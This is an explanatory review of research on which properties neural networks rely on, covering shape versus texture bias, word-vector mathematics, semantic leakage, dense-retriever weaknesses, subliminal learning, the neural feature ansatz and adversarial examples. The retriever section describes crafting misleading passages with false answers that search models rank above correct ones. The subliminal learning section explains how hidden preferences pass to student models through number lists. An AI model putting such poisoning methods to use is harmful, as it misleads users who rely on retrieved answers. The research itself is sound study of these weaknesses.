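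Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions that the study also found a new, odd link between cats and crossword puzzles. A crossword is a grid of small repeated shapes, so the label "crossword puzzle" would be least surprising for a picture filled with rows of small cats.

Silhouettes leave out much of what people use to see shape, including shading, shadows on the object and contours inside the outline. These cues help most when an object appears from an unusual angle. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) therefore used ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional computer models, to make 120,000 pictures of objects with swapped textures, seen from many viewpoints.

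In the condition without three-dimensional cues, five of the best networks correctly labeled the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People reached 87% for shape and 56% for texture. Researchers told people to name either the shape or the texture, but took the networks' answers from the probabilities of the two labels. This difference can't explain the gap in shape recognition, because the networks would have reached only about 61% even if every texture answer had counted as correct.

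Another approach is to break up the outline, so that a viewer has to join the pieces to see the object. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks this way in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, using highly fragmented black-and-white pictures from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels.

### Networks that register the whole

A network can be worse than people at recognising silhouettes and still have some grasp of global shape, and networks differ a lot in how much they have. Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, measured this with object anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, arranged differently so that each picture shows a different kind of object. The same pieces might make up a bear in one picture and a teapot in the other.

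The simplified network that adds up evidence from pieces would fail this test. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so it would give both the same label and could be right about one at most. A network has to use how the pieces are arranged to get both right, and the test's "configural shape score" measures how well it does this.

Doshi and colleagues scored 86 trained networks. Neither accuracy on ImageNet nor preference for shape over texture fully explained the differences in score. Networks with higher scores also did better on other tests that depend on shape, which suggests that the score measures an ability that extends beyond anagrams. But an image generator made the pictures, so they include only the kinds of arrangement it could produce. In a follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (2026), Doshi, Fel and colleagues looked for the internal mechanisms behind this ability.

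In *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026) gave networks more direct information about depth by using point clouds, which show an object only as points on its surface. They changed the density of the points and the object's orientation in one experiment, its local surface structure in another and the arrangement of its parts in a third. They expected networks to have learned local structure well but global shape less well. They attribute the more human-like processing to hierarchical abstraction, in which a network gradually builds larger structures from smaller ones.

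The clearest success so far comes from networks that learn from several views of a scene. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested networks trained on image sequences and information about the viewer's movement. These were the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) trained general-purpose models on visual experience from human adults and newborn chicks, then removed different kinds of experience from the training data and found that varied views linked in time drove shape learning.

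These results rule out the broad claim that artificial networks can't perceive the shape of whole objects, but not the narrower claim in *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026). Kayyam argues that purely feed-forward CNNs, in which information passes from layer to layer in one direction only, are tied to local texture by their design. Kayyam also argues that more data will not change this, and that testing methods account for much of the disagreement in the literature. Human-level accuracy in three dimensions also doesn't show which objects a network treats as alike, because a network could recover the exact shape of a lizard and still represent it as similar to a fern.

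### What a preference test can show about similarity

Cue-conflict tests usually yield a single figure, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape preference is a poor measure of how well a network recognises shapes. Suppose one network recognises the shape in 20% of pictures and the texture in 5%. Its shape preference is 20/25, or 80%. A second network that recognises the shape in 60% and the texture in 40% has a shape preference of only 60%, although it recognises three times as many shapes. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, the networks had an average texture preference of 44%, a nearly even split, but they recognised the shape in barely a third of the pictures.

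A network's preference for one property also doesn't show that its representation lacks the other. Baker and colleagues call this "the latency problem": a network may record shape but still assign a label based on texture, because texture has more influence. They therefore followed their test of competing properties with pictures that had little or no texture. Tests with these pictures can still underestimate how well a network represents shape, since an outline drawing is unlike most of the photographs it learned from.

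A more basic limitation is that these tests measure which labels a model assigns, which doesn't show how close its representations are to each other. In a typical classifier, a label's score is the dot product of the last representation with that label's own list of parameters, sometimes plus a constant. The score therefore depends on a single direction, so two images can both score high for a label without being close overall. A glass polar bear that gets the label "can opener" could still lie closer to other bears than to can openers.

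The network also has no "none of these" label. The probabilities of its labels must add up to 100%, so even a picture unlike anything in the training data gets a top label. If the top label for a glass goose is "web site", that may mean only that every other label scored even lower.

The lizard and plant case, by contrast, is direct evidence of closeness because it concerns the distances between representations, but Muttenthaler and colleagues observed it in photographs where several properties varied together. Researchers can combine the two approaches by measuring whether the representation of the cat with elephant skin lies nearer to those of ordinary cats or ordinary elephants, and repeating the measurement with many shapes and textures. That would show how much each property adds to the distance, regardless of which label the model ranks first.

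## Which unrelated things do language models link?

A language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words, and the surface properties of text can help it do so. Two passages can share words or spellings. A word can be common or rare, come early or late in a passage, and have regular neighbours, as "car" has "petrol". A model trained only on text learns about hot water from sentences in which "hot" appears near "water", not from contact with hot water.

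Language models split text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or strings of digits, and look up a vector for each one. Training produces these vectors, and for one simple kind of model we can predict them from word counts.

### How neighbours become vectors

That model is skip-gram with negative sampling, the method behind the widely used word2vec vectors. It gives every word two vectors, w for the word itself and c for the word as a neighbour. For each real pair of a word and its neighbour in the text, training adds k fake pairs in which a random word replaces the neighbour. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)).

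Let #(w, c) be the number of times a pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the counts for each word, and N the number of pairs in the text. Training then includes #(w, c) real copies of the pair and, on average, k × #(w) × #(c) / N fake ones. The model does best when its probability equals the real copies' share of the total, which gives

w · c = log[ #(w, c) × N / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k

The fraction in brackets is how many times more often the pair occurs than it would by chance. Its logarithm is the pair's pointwise mutual information. Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) showed that skip-gram implicitly factorises a table of these values, each shifted by the same constant. That is, it finds vectors whose dot products reproduce the table. *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) gives the short derivation used here. The match is exact only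 if each dot product can vary independently of the others, and *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that the original proof assumes vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are words. Real word vectors have far fewer, so they only approximate the table.

Invented counts show why the vectors for "hot" and "cold" end up close together. Suppose a text has a million pairs and "water" is the neighbour in 2,000 of them. If "hot" occurs 1,000 times, chance predicts 2 pairs with "water", and if "cold" occurs 800 times, chance predicts 1.6. If the real counts are 40 and 32, both words occur with "water" 20 times more often than chance. With k = 5, both vectors should have a dot product of about 1.4 with the vector for "water". The same is true of "weather", "drink", "tap" and most other neighbours. If the two words had the same ratio to chance for every neighbour, and the neighbours' vectors pointed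 in enough different directions, the vectors for "hot" and "cold" would be identical. They differ only because a few neighbours, such as "ice" and "oven", have different ratios for the two words.

The formula can also give misleadingly high ratios for rare words. If a word occurs once, next to a neighbour that occurs ten times, that single coincidence produces a ratio of 100,000.

### Related or similar?

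Coffee and cups have little in common, since one is a drink and the other a solid object, but they often appear together. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen designed the *SimLex-999* test (2014) around this distinction. They call a car similar to a bike, because both have wheels and carry people, but only related to petrol. They asked 500 native English speakers to rate 999 word pairs for similarity and ignore relatedness.

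Earlier tests did not separate similarity from association. In WordSim-353, the most popular at the time, "coffee" and "cup" scored 6.8 out of 10, above "car" and "train". Its instructions told raters to count opposites as similar, so a model that placed "hot" near "cold" would have been right by that standard. One model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.713 with the average WordSim-353 ratings, while the correlation between two individual raters was only 0.611. That comparison favours the model, because the average of many raters is easier to predict than one person's ratings.

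The models of 2014 scored well below the level of human agreement on SimLex-999. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) reports a correlation of 0.67 between raters, with about 50 people rating each pair. All the models that Hill and colleagues tested captured relatedness better than similarity, and they had the most difficulty with pairs like "movie" and "theater", which are strongly related but not alike. Models did better when their training data recorded grammatical links, such as which noun is the object of which verb. These links can help separate similar words from related ones, because "car" and "bike" can both be objects of "drive" but "petrol" cannot.

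### Birds, and good examples of birds

More recent models sort words into broad categories fairly well. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They grouped each model's vectors with a standard clustering method and scored how closely the groups matched the human categories, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (identical). The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. Even word2vec came close to the newer models, so information about which words appear together seems to be enough for most of this sorting.

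The models did much worse at identifying which members of a category are typical. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues ranked the items in each category by their cosine similarity to the category name and compared the rankings with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word. The layers that best separated the categories matched the human typicality ratings less closely than the first layer did.

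Part of this gap may come from using cosine to measure similarity. Parupudi found that cosine works less well on plain language models, which produced most of the low scores. The closeness of "robin" to "bird" is also an indirect test of typicality, because it depends on how people use the word "bird" as well as on what robins are like.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their categories more efficiently than people do, at the expense of nuance. This claim is less convincing because groups score better when their vectors lie close together, and the clustering method is designed to produce such groups. Some of the models' advantage therefore comes from the way it was measured.

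### Search models and literal matches

Many search systems turn a question and each stored passage into vectors, score each passage by the dot product of its vector with the question's, and return the passages with the highest scores. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested which properties of a passage raise its score. They turned facts from Wikipedia articles into 250 questions and wrote pairs of passages that differed in one respect. In the four tests below, both passages contained the answer, and the models tended to give the higher score to the one in the middle column.

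| Property | Passage with the higher score | Passage with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal match | Gives a name in the same form as the question, such as "US" | Gives another form, such as "United States" |
| Length | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Position | The answer comes first | The answer comes later |
| Repetition | Two further sentences repeat the name | Two further sentences leave the name out |

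They then paired passages that had several of these properties but no answer with passages that contained the answer. For a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first passage gave the title twice and included a sentence about mixed reviews. The second named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across eight search models, the passage with the answer scored higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs.

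Compressing a passage into one vector probably explains part of this. Some search models average the vectors of all the tokens in a passage, and most of the others also use a single vector. In a plain average of nine equally long sentences, the one with the answer contributes only a ninth, while every part of the other passage is about the game. But ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token, chose the right passage in only 7.6% of the pairs.

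These passages were designed to make the models fail, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary searches fail. One of the models, Dragon+, ranked the wrong passage higher in almost 99% of these pairs. Yet in a standard test with 2.7 million passages, its top ten results included 74% of the relevant passages. But the weakness is easy to exploit. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the misleading passages, the search models ranked them above the right ones every time. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it had the right passage, but did worse with the false one than with no passage.

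### From yellow to school buses

Links between words also affect what models write. When GPT-4o was told that a man likes yellow and asked to complete a sentence about his job, it wrote that he was a school bus driver. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues call this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). In their other examples, the favourite food of a man who likes koalas is eucalyptus leaves, and a firefighter's favourite song is "Ring of Fire".

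The study tested 13 models from the GPT and Llama families on 109 prompts, each paired with a control that left out one word, such as "yellow". A case counts as leakage if the completion of the full prompt is closer in meaning to that word than the control completion is. With no leakage, this would happen half the time. It happened 61% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and on which of three automatic similarity measures was used.

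If a share p of the completions leak and the rest split evenly, the rate is p + (1 − p)/2, so a rate of 75% corresponds to leaks in half of the completions. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study also judged completions from the largest Llama 3 model with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Their judgments gave a rate of 66.7%, which corresponds to leaks in about a third of the completions. These human judgments are a check on the automatic measures, which come from language models that may make the same links.

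Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions. For the smaller Llama 3 model, the leak rate rose from 69.6% to 78.1% on one measure. Gonen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning rewards specific, informative answers, such as "school bus driver" rather than "teacher".

Some of these links may be good guesses about how people write. A writer who mentions that a character likes yellow usually has a reason, and people also respond faster to a word after seeing a related one. Idioms are stronger evidence that models link unrelated things. In one prompt, a woman gave a man "the green light" for a project, and the next day he sent out an invitation in an envelope. Asked to fill in the envelope's colour, GPT-3.5 chose bright green. The phrase has nothing to do with colour in that sentence, so the link must come from how "green" is used elsewhere.

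### Numbers that carry a preference

Language models can also form links that people would be unlikely to guess, unlike the one between yellow and school buses. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described such a link, which they named subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on those lists. The student came to name owls as its favourite animal more often, although the lists contained only numbers.

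Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per teacher. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B but found a weaker one in Gemma 3 and almost none in Ministral. The largest effects involved politicians. A Qwen student trained on ordinary lists named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for one trained on lists from a Trump-loving teacher. For elephants, dogs and tigers, the effect was reversed, and students of animal-loving teachers gave a proper answer only about half the time.

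Other kinds of text can also pass on a preference. Chess moves did so, though less well than numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), student models trained on faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences strongly picked up two of five animal preferences.

### Are owls entangled with 087?

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that some numbers and animals are entangled in the model's output. A language model scores each possible next token t by the dot product of its last representation h with an output vector u_t. It has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand units, so the output vectors can't all be at right angles. If the prompt moves h a distance ε along the vector for "owl", the score for "087" changes by

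ε × (u_owl · u_087)

If that dot product is positive, a teacher model that favours owls outputs "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learns to output "087" more often also raises its score for "owl".

Zur and colleagues found some support for this. Telling Qwen that it loved the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%, without any training. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in lists from teachers that loved that animal. But when they stopped a teacher from writing improbable tokens, which should remove most of these numbers, the success rate for owls fell only from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that improbable tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it. They suggested that some entangled tokens might be more probable than expected, or that other mechanisms might also be involved.

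Later work has weakened the account. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that Schrodi and colleagues found preferences still passed to the student when training left out the entangled tokens. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, a simple classifier could barely tell a teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.50. A small excess of certain numbers could still add up over thousands of lists. But the effect grew when the researchers allowed only one-digit numbers, which is harder to explain because "087" could then play no special role.

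Velmurugan (2026) tested the geometry directly in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, using prompts like the one about the number 23. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the similarity of the output vectors correlated at only 0.188 with how much a number made the model favour an animal. In the 70-billion version, the correlation fell to 0.108. Two small Qwen models showed no positive link. These tests involved no training, so they can't show how students learn. Madl (2026) tested training in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* and found that entanglement contributes to the effect of number lists but isn't the main cause.

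Blank and colleagues offer a better-supported explanation. They averaged a model's representations with and without the instruction to love an animal, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Removing this direction from the teacher while it generated its lists eliminated nearly all of the effect. Students trained on unaltered lists shifted along almost the same direction, and reversing that shift removed more than half of the preference. Students also acquired random directions that researchers had added to a teacher, though these produced no recognisable trait. On this account, the direction affects the whole distribution of numbers, so no single number has to be linked to owls.

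The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by learning a small correction to the model's parameters and leaving the parameters themselves unchanged. With Qwen's standard opening instructions and the LoRA setting that worked best with them, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. This fell to 12.9% when they removed those instructions after training. It reached 97.9% in students trained and tested with instructions that named ChatGPT. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. But LoRA can't be the only cause, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports stronger effects from training only the table of token vectors, even in Llama 3 models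 that had shown little effect before.

The account based on directions also explains why a preference rarely passes between different models, since each model has its own direction for a trait. When Blank and colleagues added Qwen's direction for a trait to Qwen, the model got better at predicting the number lists it had written under that trait. They also tested another language model, OLMo, which got worse at predicting Qwen's lists when they added OLMo's own direction for the same trait.

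## How does training decide which properties count?

Image models give a lot of weight to fur, and search models give a lot to a repeated name. Training produces these weights as it corrects a network's parameters, without anyone choosing them. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a property counts in proportion to its influence on the network's answer.

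### How a layer measures its input

In the example of the fox, the cat and the starfish, a network gave a property more weight by stretching its coordinate. We can read this stretching from a layer's parameters. Let W be the layer's table of parameters and let x and y be two inputs, which could be photographs or the outputs of an earlier layer. Before any cut-off, the layer turns them into Wx and Wy. The squared length of a vector v is vᵀv, where the raised T means swapping rows and columns, so the squared distance between the two results is

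‖Wx − Wy‖² = (x − y)ᵀ WᵀW (x − y)

The table WᵀW is therefore the learned metric at that layer. For two properties, we can write it as [[a, b], [b, c]], one row after the other. If two inputs differ by d₁ in the first property and d₂ in the second, then

squared distance = a d₁² + 2b d₁d₂ + c d₂²

The numbers a and c are weights like those for kind and colour in the fox example, which had no equivalent of b. If b is positive, differences in the same direction reinforce each other, and differences in opposite directions partly cancel out.

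This metric describes a single layer. Distances further on also depend on the later layers, and on the cut-offs between them.

### Weight in proportion to influence

Radhakrishnan and colleagues call their rule the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess about the form of a solution. To apply it, we first take one training example and measure how fast the prediction f changes as each input property changes. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, ∇f. We then multiply every number in the gradient by every other number and by itself, which gives a table called the outer product. Averaging these tables over all n training examples gives the average gradient outer product. The ansatz states that, in a trained network, the learned metric is proportional to this average:

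WᵀW ∝ (1/n) × [∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ]

As Pasternak (2025) explains in *K-Inverse-RFM*, each number on the table's diagonal is the average squared influence of one property. A property that never affects the answer has zeros throughout its row and column, so the metric ignores it.

Suppose a network's prediction is 3 × texture + 1 × shape. The gradient is (3, 1) for every input, and its outer product is [[9, 3], [3, 1]]. Apart from a constant factor, the squared distance between two items is then

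9 × (texture difference)² + 6 × (texture difference) × (shape difference) + (shape difference)² = (3 × texture difference + shape difference)²

| Difference in texture | Difference in shape | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 |

The two items in the last row differ in both properties, and their difference in shape is the largest in the table. Their distance is still zero because the effects of these two differences on the prediction cancel out. A network trained only to make this prediction can do so without distinguishing the two items.

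Training the network to give a second answer can separate the two items again. If it must also predict shape as a separate output, we add the outer product of the gradient (0, 1) to the table, which becomes [[9, 3], [3, 2]]. The squared distance between the items is now 9. By this reasoning, a classifier with a thousand labels has to distinguish many more things than one that only detects glasses.

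Later versions of the ansatz raise the average to a power, often 1/2. For the single prediction, this only divides every number in the table by √10. When properties affect separate outputs, it changes their relative weights. If one output is 3 × texture and another is 1 × shape, the average gives weights of 9 and 1, and the power 1/2 changes them to 3 and 1.

### A star in the corner

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the ansatz on fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They trained some of these networks on face photographs from the CelebA dataset, each to detect one attribute. In the first layer, the correlation between the learned metric and the average gradient outer product ranged from 0.970 for neckties to 0.998 for smiles.

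They also trained networks on 121 datasets of tabular records and found a median correlation above 0.85. They started the first layer's parameters near zero and subtracted the starting values before comparing the tables, and both choices favoured a good match. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the match is typically close but imperfect and depends on the starting parameters, the network's design, the data and the training procedure.

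The diagonal of the metric shows how much each pixel counts. For a network that detected glasses, the diagonal traced the shape of a pair of glasses. A second network, whose first layer did not learn, fitted the training photographs equally well but made more mistakes on new ones.

Training can also put nearly all the weight on something irrelevant. In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues took 1,000 photographs of trucks and planes and added a small star to the top left corner of each, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star covered 7 by 8 pixels of a 96 by 96 picture, or about 0.6%. The trained network relied on the star alone. By its learned metric, a truck with a black star should lie close to the planes, though the researchers did not test such pictures.

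The lipstick detector learned from 40,000 photographs of faces with no planted clue. It classified 90.79% of new faces correctly, but it relied on the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave every test face the same person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.22 points, to about 64%. People who wear lipstick may often wear eye make-up too, which would make the eyes a useful clue, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the importance of the eyes, because the researchers used the network's own sensitivity to choose which pixels around them to replace. Even so, the small drop from replacing the lips shows that the detector depended little on the lipstick itself.

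These correlations don't show whether influence produces the weights or merely accompanies them. To test whether the rule is enough to produce such weights, Radhakrishnan and colleagues built it into a kernel machine, an older kind of program that predicts from an item's closeness to the training examples. Their version starts with equal weights for all properties, then repeatedly learns to predict, measures each property's influence, and uses the result as its new metric.

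On the same 121 datasets, this program averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for a kernel machine with fixed weights and 79.37% for neural networks. On 12 face tasks, the main direction of its metric correlated above 0.99 with that of a network's first layer. It also learned to rely on the star. The rule can therefore produce these weights, including the unwanted ones, without a neural network.

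These kernel machines do not reproduce everything networks do. Pasternak found that they fell well behind networks on arithmetic problems when some of the training answers were wrong or some kinds of problem were much more common than others. Changing how the program used the training labels closed some or all of the gap.

### Proofs and counterexamples

The simplest proof shows why training might produce such a match. Suppose a network has only one training example, x, and training changes only the first layer, whose parameters all start at zero. Each correction to W is then a column of numbers times xᵀ, so W always has the form vxᵀ, and WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. The gradient of the prediction is Wᵀ times another vector, so it is a multiple of x, and its outer product is also a multiple of xxᵀ. The two tables are therefore proportional after any number of corrections.

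With more examples, the corrections no longer all point along the same input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still proved the ansatz for a single correction starting from zero, and for some two-layer networks without cut-offs. They also proved a version for networks with cut-offs, but that proof requires the later layers to be random and extremely wide, and it relies on a simplifying assumption about the gradients.

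In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) extended the proof to networks of any depth without cut-offs, provided that neighbouring layers start in balance. They found that the right power is 1 divided by the number of layers. In the example with separate outputs for texture and shape, where the average gives weights of 9 and 1, the first layer of a five-layer network would favour texture by only 9^(1/5) to 1, or about 1.55 to 1. Each further layer would multiply the ratio by 1.55 again, until it reached 9 to 1 at the output. Weak preferences in each layer can therefore build up to a strong one, which a test of the first layer alone would underestimate.

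The ansatz can fail in networks with cut-offs. Tansley and colleagues give the example of a network that replaces negative values of two properties with zero and adds the results. Its first layer treats the properties separately, with the metric [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. But when both are positive, both affect the output, so the average gradient outer product is proportional to [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. No power of this matrix is proportional to the metric. The failure is mild, because the cosine similarity between the two matrices is about 0.89.

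In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) built a much worse case by training a network to compute 0.02 × x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ on data in which nearly every input was (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, small changes in x₃ or x₄ alone have no effect, so the average gradient outer product reflects mostly x₁ and x₂. But the network must have larger parameters for x₃ and x₄, which matter much more on the few other inputs. The cosine similarity between the two tables was below 0.068. A property can therefore have a large weight because of rare cases, even if it hardly affects the answer on typical ones.

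Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived another formula that must hold once training has settled, if it also pulls all the parameters gently towards zero, as training often does. At that point, the pull exactly balances the corrections from the data. If λ is the strength of the pull, hᵢ the layer's input for example i, and gᵢ the gradient of the error with respect to that input, then

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) × [g₁h₁ᵀ + … + gₙhₙᵀ]

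By this formula, a property's weight depends on how strongly it is present in the input and how much changing it would affect the error. In the constructed case, the right-hand side had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the learned metric. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also show why the ansatz usually gives similar results, at least for one family of kernel machines. Their formula gives little information about the earlier stages of training, when its two sides can differ widely.

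*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* shows that training makes networks more sensitive to properties that are common in their input.

In convolutional networks, the ansatz applies to the small patches that the filters cover rather than to whole pictures. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, found correlations above 0.9 between the two tables in every layer of AlexNet and VGG-13, both trained on ImageNet. They proved this version for only one correction, under restrictive conditions. In the early layers, both tables emphasised edges, and a kernel machine that used the same rule on patches also learned to detect edges.

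This may help explain why VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-13, handled scrambled silhouettes but not jagged outlines. A metric on patches can weight edges heavily, but only later layers could respond to how the patches are arranged.

*Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, a later paper from the same line of research, extends the evidence to recurrent networks and to transformers, the design behind most language models. The support for these networks is still empirical because none of the proofs above covers a full transformer. In UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn*, Mikhail Belkin, one of the researchers, says the mechanism explains "at least some of how" networks attend selectively.

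### Patterns that people cannot see

In a smaller version of the experiment, with 553 training photographs, relying on the star improved the network's score, so it was not simply a mistake. The network soon got nearly all the training photographs right but only about 80% of the test photographs. With further training, the weight shifted to the star and the test score rose to 99.38%, because the test photographs had stars too.

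Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs also contain reliable clues that people would never use. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. For example, a classifier may label an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though it still looks exactly like a dog to us. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the alteration adds a faint pattern that is more common in photographs of cats, whereas many researchers had treated the error as a defect in the classifier.

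"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a property as useful if its value tends to match the correct label. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and f(x) is the property's value in picture x, then the average of y × f(x) is above zero for a useful property. A useful property is robust if this average stays above zero even after the most damaging small change to each picture. Training that rewards only correct labels gives no added reward for using robust properties.

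To test whether faint patterns are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a new label for each picture, changed the picture slightly until a standard classifier gave it that label, and stored it under that label. To a person, the resulting collection seemed full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. The researchers then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet.

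| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each old label always replaced by the same new one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing because what a person sees in those training pictures consistently goes with the wrong label. If all the dogs are labeled "cat", a classifier that learned what dogs look like should call a normal dog a cat. A classifier that relied only on visible properties should therefore do worse than guessing, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. This classifier reached 43.7%, which it could do only by using the faint patterns.

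Ilyas and colleagues adjusted a photograph until a standard classifier's representation of it nearly matched that of a different, randomly chosen photograph. The result still looked more like the first photograph. When they repeated this with a classifier trained to resist small alterations, the adjusted pictures contained mainly properties that people can see. A new classifier trained on those pictures in the ordinary way was also fairly resistant to small alterations.

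The faint patterns also worked for networks of different designs, whereas the preference for owls that passed through lists of numbers rarely spread from one kind of language model to another. The patterns therefore seem to be at least partly a property of the photographs, not just of one network's parameters.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between two metrics. In a simplified case, two classes differ in their average properties, and the properties vary independently within each class. The data then suggest dividing each squared difference by the variance of that property, which measures how much it normally varies:

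squared distance = d₁²/v₁ + d₂²/v₂

Suppose the first property has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01. The classifier then gives a difference of 0.1 in the second as much weight as a difference of 1 in the first. Ordinary distance treats the two properties alike, so the smaller difference hardly matters. Training with altered examples makes the classifier act as if every property varied more, which evens out the weights. In this sense, faint patterns are unreliable only under what Ilyas and colleagues call a "human-selected notion of similarity".

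### Bugs as well as features

The paper drew six published comments, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) summarise in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the main result. No attempt to reproduce the experiments failed.

Another possible explanation is that slight changes towards the label "cat" might add a trace of properties that people can see in cats, too weak to notice in any one picture but consistent enough for a network to learn. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh found that this contributed a little when the new labels were random. He found no sign of it when each old label always had the same replacement, so it does not explain the 43.7%.

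Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some alterations contain no useful pattern. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others still classified the image correctly. These changes fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas changes made in the usual way fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment with both kinds of change. A network trained on images with the usual changes scored 23.7% on normal photographs, and one trained on images with his changes scored 2.5%, well below chance.

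Nakkiran produced the same weakness with data that contained no faint pattern. Each picture was all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the pictures had the wrong label. Early in training, the network was robust to tiny alterations. After it had memorised even the wrong labels, a tiny alteration changed its answer for almost every test picture.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers replied that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful patterns. Their argument required only that such patterns exist, because fixing the other defects would not remove them. This seems right, and later work keeps the distinction. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of parameters.

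In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures that all had the wrong label, and it still did better than guessing on normal photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explain how this can happen. A fairly good classifier may link green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass as a frog. From this mistaken label, a new network also learns to link frogs with green, a property anyone can see, which helps it recognise real frogs.

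Visible and invisible patterns may also be less distinct than the original experiment suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some faint patterns that look meaningless by themselves are entangled with properties that people recognise. Others may be accidents of how the photographs were collected.

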